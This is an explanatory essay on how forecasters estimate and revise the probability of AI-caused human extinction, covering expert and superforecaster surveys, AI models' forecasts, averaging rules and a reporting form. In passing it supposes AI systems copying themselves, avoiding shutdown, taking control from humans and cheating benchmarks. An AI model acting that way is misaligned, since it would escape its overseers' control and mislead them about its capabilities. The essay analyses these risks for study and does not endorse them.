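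Forecasters with high estimates and those with low estimates agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are two and a half to three times as high as the LEAP experts'. The models' forecasts came after the attack on Hugging Face and the experts' came before it, which may explain some of the gap. The models' forecasts also varied, with Claude Opus 5's at 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra's at 7.5%.

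The institute then asked each model to assume that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The largest possible increase was fourfold, because the models gave a score that high or higher a 25% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that about a year earlier the institute had found them significantly worse at questions like this one, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

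Experts can also commit in advance to revising their estimates if a test gives a specific result. Longterm Wiki describes a study by the institute in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert said that certain AI milestones would raise this risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA could bring it back down to almost 0.3%. Anyone revising an estimate after such a milestone should check whether the safeguards exist before multiplying it by five.

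### The AI safety leaders' 25%

A much higher figure comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity. The 59 who let the organizers share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34.1% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

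People who think AI is likely to be disastrous are more likely to work on preventing it, and this alone can produce a high median estimate among those who do. If 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 100 put it at 40%, the median is 5%. But if those at 40% are ten times as likely to attend a meeting on the subject, they will make up 53% of the people there, and the median there will be 40%.

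One critic added that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a set of views, then gave them memos by central figures in the same circle. The organizers accepted that the group was selected but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. They had also warned that the sample probably leans toward people who already take these risks seriously.

The question also covered a wide range of outcomes. It didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that permanently ended civilization could count. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that extinction would eventually follow about a quarter of AI takeovers. If the whole 25% estimate came from AI takeovers, his guess would imply about a 6% chance of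 extinction.

Other surveys show how much the choice of outcome can change an estimate. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes one in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to be catastrophic on current trends. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP asked about something smaller still, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance and experts 62%, so although the two groups disagree about the worst outcomes, superforecasters don't expect less harm from AI in general.

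In the February survey, respondents who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation was only −0.25, so differences in their timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

### Concerned and skeptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tested more directly whether expectations about AI progress explain why people disagree about risk. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants.

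Skeptical and concerned participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused them to change their estimates.

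The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment.

One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the skeptics, and several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But the institute expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

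The institute gives an example of an informative question for a skeptic who starts at 1%. The skeptic sees a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 3.37%. Any other result would lower it to 0.41%. Even the alarming result would leave the skeptic's estimate far below the concerned group's 20%.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. They gave similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics.

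So AI can pass many tests earlier than forecast without giving a skeptic much reason to revise. A rapid advance from human-level AI to something far more powerful would give skeptics more reason, because they expected it to take centuries. The Hugging Face attack is also closer to the evidence they asked for than any benchmark score is. It may not settle the question about METR, which concerned copying and shutdown. But a skeptic who remains at 0.12% should be able to explain why the attack has so little effect on their estimate.

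### Whether missing the speed means missing the risk

Robins's argument for trusting superforecasters less is plausible if their errors about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it is have the same cause. According to the institute, the skeptics in the collaboration relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption would make someone underestimate both benchmark scores and the chance of a sudden disaster. However, short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with estimates of long-term risk.

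We can avoid some of this dispute by separating the panel's forecast of speed from its view of the danger. If the superforecasters were wrong only about speed, replacing their forecast with certainty of rapid progress would roughly double their 2.4%, to about 5%. Someone who thinks the right figure is 25% therefore needs a reason, separate from the superforecasters' record on AI progress, to think rapid progress would be more dangerous than the superforecasters believe.

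*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to relying on any of these numbers. It points out that nobody would act on an 80% forecast of aliens landing without asking for the evidence, and that estimates of extinction risk don't come from a validated method. Its authors aren't against forecasting in general, and one of them advises LEAP. Their main concern is that governments owe the public an explanation for costly policies. Private forecasters owe no such explanation, but the objection still matters when they decide how far to defer to a panel. If a panel's number doesn't come from a tested method, the reasons its members give deserve at least as much attention as the number.

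### Experts who share information

Agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they have different information. Suppose three experts start at 5%, and each sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their estimate to 9.5%. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it would double the odds three times, from 1:19 to 8:19, which is 30%. If all three read the same METR report, that person would double the odds only once and arrive at 9.5%.

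Shared assumptions have a similar effect. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 59 respondents give estimates with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent respondents is 3.2. Asking 1,000 people with the same correlation would raise it only to 3.3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI risk, but there are signs that people's estimates are correlated. A critic noticed that the background reading in one of the institute's studies listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

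A larger group can also forecast worse if the extra members are bad forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. The ten best programs together scored almost level with the professionals, at −0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08.

### Averaging the estimates

A forecaster who wants to use both groups from the adversarial collaboration has to combine 20% with 0.12%. A linear average gives 10.1%. Averaging the log-odds of two estimates is equivalent to multiplying their odds and taking the square root. The odds here are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the combined odds are about 0.017, a probability of 1.7%.

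The two rules also respond differently when a group changes its mind.

| Concerned group | Skeptics | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.0012% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

If the skeptics raise their estimate tenfold, the linear average hardly changes, but the log-odds average triples. If the concerned group doubles its estimate, the linear average doubles and the log-odds average rises by about 60%. The log-odds average is very sensitive to estimates near zero, and a single estimate of exactly zero would make it zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that estimate for AI extinction.

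The log-odds average has the advantage of being consistent with Bayes' rule. If both groups double their odds after the same news, the combined odds also double, and 1.7% becomes 3.4%. The linear average gives 16.8% if each group updates first, but 18.3% if we update the 10.1% directly. The results differ because the news also makes the concerned group more likely to be right, so its weight should rise slightly above one half.

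The choice of averaging rule matters little when the estimates are close together. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, combined estimates of 10%, 10%, 40% and 12% for a third world war using the geometric mean, which is close to the log-odds average for low probabilities. This gave 15%, while a linear average would have given 18%. Either rule is adequate when forecasters broadly agree about how the world works and their estimates differ mainly because of noise.

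The skeptics and the concerned group disagree about much more than that. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the concerned group understands the situation correctly, and would put the risk at 20% if it does, then the forecaster's overall estimate must be at least 10%, however confident the skeptics are. The linear average therefore seems the better choice here, though the evidence doesn't show that the chance is 50%. If the chance that the concerned group is right were 20%, the combined estimate would be 4.1%.

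Someone whose own estimate is far from a panel's faces the same choice. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander notes that he had given AI extinction a 33% chance, far above the tournament's figures. Giving equal weight to his 33% and the AI experts' 3% yields 18% with a linear average and 11% with log-odds. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the results are 17% and 4%. A forecaster should therefore choose an averaging rule before the news arrives and apply it to both the old and the new estimates. Switching from log-odds to a linear average would raise the collaboration's combined figure from 1.7% to 10.1% even if no one had changed their estimate.

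## Saying how large the change is

A forecaster who revises an estimate has to tell other people how much it changed. "Significantly higher" is too vague, because it could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 50%. Which of those is the larger change depends on how we measure it.

### Points, multiples and likelihood ratios

Subtracting the old estimate from the new one gives the change in percentage points. Dividing the new estimate by the old one gives the change as a multiple. Dividing the new odds by the old odds gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to justify the change.

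| Revision | Percentage points | Multiple | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 30% to 50% | 20 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 9 |

The rise from 30% to 50% is ten times as large as the rise from 1% to 3% in percentage points, but smaller as a multiple and as a likelihood ratio. The multiple and the likelihood ratio can also disagree. Going from 50% to 90% less than doubles the estimate, while going from 1% to 3% triples it, yet the rise to 90% takes much stronger evidence.

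The multiple and the likelihood ratio differ because the multiple leaves out the change in the probability of survival. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the probability of extinction rises, multiplied by the factor by which the probability of survival falls. When an estimate rises from 50% to 90%, extinction becomes 1.8 times as likely and survival falls fivefold, from 50% to 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 9. When an estimate rises from 1% to 3%, the probability of survival hardly changes, so the two measures are nearly equal.

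Percentage points are the right scale for most decisions. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a rise of 2 points adds about 160 million expected deaths, and a rise of 20 points adds 1.6 billion. The likelihood ratio is better for judging whether the evidence justifies the revision. After the same news about speed, Nadia raised her estimate by about 5 points and Tom raised his by about 6, but her likelihood ratio was 1.5 and his was 2.3.

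The word "significantly" is also unclear. In statistics, it means that a result would be unlikely if only chance were at work, but nobody can test that for one person's estimate of a unique event. In ordinary speech, it means "enough to matter", which depends on what the speaker thinks matters.

### How people read words for probability

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. A State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

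Kent wanted to give such words fixed meanings, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later did so, using "very likely", for example, for a probability of at least 90%. But David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the panel's sentences took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended, and in 2014 they reported the same pattern across 24 countries. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

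Andrew and Michael Mauboussin got a result much like Kent's in a 2018 survey of 1,700 people. Most respondents took a "real possibility" to mean a probability between about 20% and 80%. Harris and Corner (2011) found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a more severe outcome, and few outcomes are more severe than extinction.

"Significantly higher" is harder to interpret than any of these phrases, because the reader has to guess both the old number and the new one. Readers may also expect the estimate to rise again, as people tended to do in Hohle and Teigen (2015) when they learned that a forecast had gone up. A forecaster who has updated properly expects no further change on average, so some readers will be more worried than the forecaster.

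### Three statements from September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" fits almost any probability above zero. Three better-known researchers then gave their own views, and many people took these as signs that experts had become more worried.

| | Statement in September 2026 | Closest earlier figure | Same outcome? | Same date? |
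|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | None given with the statement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term | 22% for an AI takeover, with no end date (2023) | Nearly | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade is "not unreasonable" | 10% to 20% for extinction within 30 years (2024) | Yes | No |

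Hubinger's estimate is the clearest because his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), includes both an outcome and a deadline. But ">10%" is only a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%, and the odds at 60% are about 12 times the odds at 11%.

He gave no earlier figure alongside it, so we can't tell from the post whether his estimate had risen. GDN Online links his figure to how quickly AI is advancing, and NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports him saying that self-improving AI is arriving faster than expected. If so, his ten-year estimate has probably gone up, because dangerous AI is more likely to arrive before 2036. An increase for that reason would be little evidence that he thinks such AI is more dangerous than he used to. Financial Express adds that the figure is his own view and not Anthropic's, and that he considers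 the risk from today's models low.

Some reports changed his deadline. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article gives a chance of more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", but the article itself reads "within the next decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years to 2036, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so a reader who relied on the summary would think his estimate for that period was more than twice as high as it was.

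Christiano described the risk without giving a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. It reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of people losing control of AI "in the very near term", with catastrophic and permanent results. He was less optimistic before than this suggests, since the detailed figures he published in 2023 were not low.

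*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out Christiano's figures. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He gave 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover and another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war, but he gave no separate figure for extinction. His broadest figure was 46%, for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

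A few weeks before he published them, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed his estimate as 10% to 20%. Anyone comparing that range with the 46% would have thought his estimate had more than doubled in weeks, though the two figures may not cover the same outcome.

The closest match to "irreversible loss of control" is the 22% for takeover, but that figure had no deadline. If he now expects powerful AI sooner, he could truthfully start calling the near-term risk "meaningful" without changing his mind about how dangerous AI is.

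In another part of his statement, quoted by Axios, he says he expects that we will permanently lose control of superintelligence if we build it "without more robust alignment", and adds that most people could then die. "I expect" implies a probability above 50%. In 2023 he put the risk of takeover by AI systems that humans had built at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, and at perhaps 80% to 90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely. He may have become more pessimistic, since even today's alignment involves some effort. But superintelligence would also be harder to control than the AI he was describing then. His remark that most people could die is consistent with his earlier figures, in which about half of takeovers killed most people.

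In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano was joining its board, he wrote that AI capabilities had "advanced very rapidly in the last year". He didn't say how much of this he had expected, so we can't tell how much it should have changed his estimate of extinction risk.

NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC asked Hinton on 9 September whether he would put the probability of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Because Derbyshire supplied both the number and the deadline, someone whose own estimate was 5% or 25% might have given the same answer.

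In December 2024 he had told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly over the 30 years, about 3.5% to 7% would fall in the first ten. On that assumption, 10% within a decade is between 1.4 and 2.9 times his earlier ten-year risk, even though 10% is at the bottom of his earlier range. The increase would be larger if he had thought most of the danger lay in the later decades.

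According to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he used to think in terms of a 30 to 50 year timeline, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 years or less. His risk estimate has stayed close to 10% throughout.

Hinton has also used the same range for different things. In 2025 he told CBS News that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking control from humans, an outcome people might survive. In 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people who were less worried. We can't tell which of these numbers his answer in September was based on. We can conclude only that he probably thinks extinction in the next ten years is more likely than he did in 2024, perhaps twice as likely.

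### Whether the numbers have any basis

Some critics think these figures shouldn't be compared because they are meaningless. After Coxon's resignation, Talking Points Memo argued that AI researchers were assigning probabilities to things without the ability or framework to do so. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most careful version of this argument. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from the laws of physics. Nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. David Thorstad's doubts about method, mentioned earlier, are similar.

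According to Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks most of the AI researchers who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect the extinction event to come from. He finds Coxon's warning plausible but thinks it exaggerates what AI will do soon. His criticism is a reason to ask biologists and security specialists for their own estimates, but it applies less to people who expect a superintelligence to find methods that no specialist has thought of.

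The critics are right that no one has a tested method, but people who avoid numbers still make judgments of probability. The Talking Points Memo article also calls extinction "a very real risk", which expresses a probability in words, and the Mauboussins' survey suggests that readers will differ widely about what that phrase means.

NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, while also saying that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Ruling out 1% requires some knowledge of the risk, so he must think that we know enough to exclude some numbers, which is a modest claim and probably true.

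That is enough for some decisions. A government that would fund more safety research at any risk above 1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 3% or 30%. But if it would halt AI development only at a risk above 20%, the difference matters and the critics' objection is serious.

The objection is also stronger against small revisions than against the estimates themselves. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% on one day, 66% on the next and 33% on the day after. Going from 33% to 66% would normally require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4, but his answer could move that far without any. Forecasters whose answers vary this much can't learn anything from a 10-point rise in their own estimates. To find out how much their answers vary, they could write down an estimate every week for a few months without looking at the earlier ones.

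Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who uses the number this way may keep saying 10% whatever happens, because they remain just as uncertain. They should explain this, or other people will conclude that they think the news made no difference.

### Ranges

A range can express this uncertainty better than a single number if the forecaster explains what it covers. "1% to 10%" might describe how much the forecaster's answer varies from day to day, or the estimates they think a reasonable person could hold. It might also be two separate estimates, 1% for extinction and 10% for some milder disaster.

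The direction of a change can be clear even when the old and new ranges overlap. Suppose a forecaster considers any starting estimate from 1% to 10% reasonable, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The 1% becomes 2.9% and the 10% becomes 25%. The old and new ranges overlap between 2.9% and 10%, but the estimate has gone up from every starting point, so the forecaster can be certain of the direction. The size of the rise is still uncertain, anywhere from 2 to 15 percentage points.

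If the forecaster is unsure about the likelihood ratio, the direction of the change can be uncertain too. If the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4, the new range runs from 0.8% to 31%. This range looks much more alarming because its top has risen so far, but a ratio below 1 would lower the estimate. A range for the likelihood ratio is therefore worth publishing alongside the range for the estimate. If the likelihood ratio's whole range is above 1, the forecaster can say that the risk has gone up.

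Lower limits like Hubinger's come with no upper limit. They are easier to defend than a full range and may be enough to support a particular policy, but readers tend to remember the limit as if it were the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants to AI safety, did slightly better in 2016. His forecast for transformative AI arriving within 20 years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and "at least 1% with high robustness". He showed how firmly he held each limit, but not how high he thought the probability might be.

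### A form for reporting a revision

A forecaster can report a revision in a dozen lines. The entries below come from a fictional forecaster who published an estimate of 2% a few years ago and now estimates 16%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Death of all humans, caused by AI |
| End date | 2060 (the old estimate ran to 2040) |
| Old estimate, as published | 2% |
| Old estimate, restated for 2060 | 4% |
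| Old estimate, after correcting the model | 5% |
| Probability given in advance to progress this fast | 25% |
| Conditional risks in the corrected model | 11% if progress is this fast, 3% if slower |
| Estimate after the evidence about speed | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio for evidence about safety | 1.5 |
| New estimate | 16% |
| Eventual estimate, on the corrected model and now | 12%, 18% |
| Usual variation from week to week | 2 points either way |

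The published estimate has risen by 14 points, or eightfold. Two of those points come from the later end date and one from correcting the model. The other 11 come from evidence, about 6 from evidence on speed and 5 from evidence on safety. The evidence has therefore roughly tripled the estimate, a much smaller change than the eightfold rise in the published figure.

The form also lets readers check the forecaster's work. The two conditional risks, weighted 25 to 75, average 5%, as they should. Progress this fast multiplied the estimate by 2.2, which is within the maximum possible factor of 4. The estimate for 2060 has tripled, while the estimate of eventual risk has risen by only half, from 12% to 18%, so much of the increase comes from dangerous AI arriving sooner.

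The number of points attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the forecaster makes the changes, as it did with Robins. Likelihood ratios depend less on the order because they multiply. It is simplest to keep the order used here, with the end date first, then the model, then the evidence, so that the forecaster applies the evidence to an estimate they still believe.

Most people won't fill in the whole form, but a one-sentence version is still useful, such as "I gave extinction by 2060 about 5% and now give it 16%, and I had thought progress this fast had a one in four chance." Hubinger's post gives only the outcome, the date and a lower limit for the new estimate, and Christiano's statement gives only the outcome and a rough date.

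### Writing down the revision in advance

Forecasters can make their next revision easier to judge by writing it down in advance. They choose a milestone and a date, estimate how likely the milestone is to be reached by then, and record what their risk estimate would be if it is reached and if it isn't. They should also name who will decide whether it has been reached.

For example, a forecaster might put extinction risk at 8% and give a 20% chance that METR will find, before the end of 2028, that an AI system can copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. They write that they would go to 14% if this happens and to 6.5% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 6.5% = 8%, which matches their current estimate. If they had instead written 20% and 8% for those two cases, the average would have been 10.4%, and they would have to change one of their numbers now.

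Writing this down also makes it harder for the forecaster to explain away a milestone once it is reached, or to treat it as shocking when they had thought it quite likely. It commits them to lowering the estimate if the milestone is missed, which people rarely remember to do because missed milestones don't make headlines.

Other news will arrive before 2028, so the 14% may be out of date by then. The forecaster can avoid this by recording likelihood ratios. Going from 8% to 14% multiplies the odds by about 1.9, and going from 8% to 6.5% multiplies them by 0.8. If other evidence has raised the estimate to 12% by the time METR reports its finding, the ratio of 1.9 raises it to about 20%. This works only if the other evidence doesn't overlap with the milestone.

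A commitment shouldn't bind a forecaster who learns that the milestone didn't mean what they thought it would. A model might reach a benchmark score by cheating, or pass a test of copying itself only because the testers had left it a password. The forecaster can then use a different number from the one they wrote down, but should still publish the original and explain the difference.

Public figures would benefit from this too, because critics already judge them by their old predictions. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton had to respond to an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Although no one will ever be able to check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome, anyone can check whether a forecaster expected a milestone and whether they then changed their estimate by as much as they had said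 they would.
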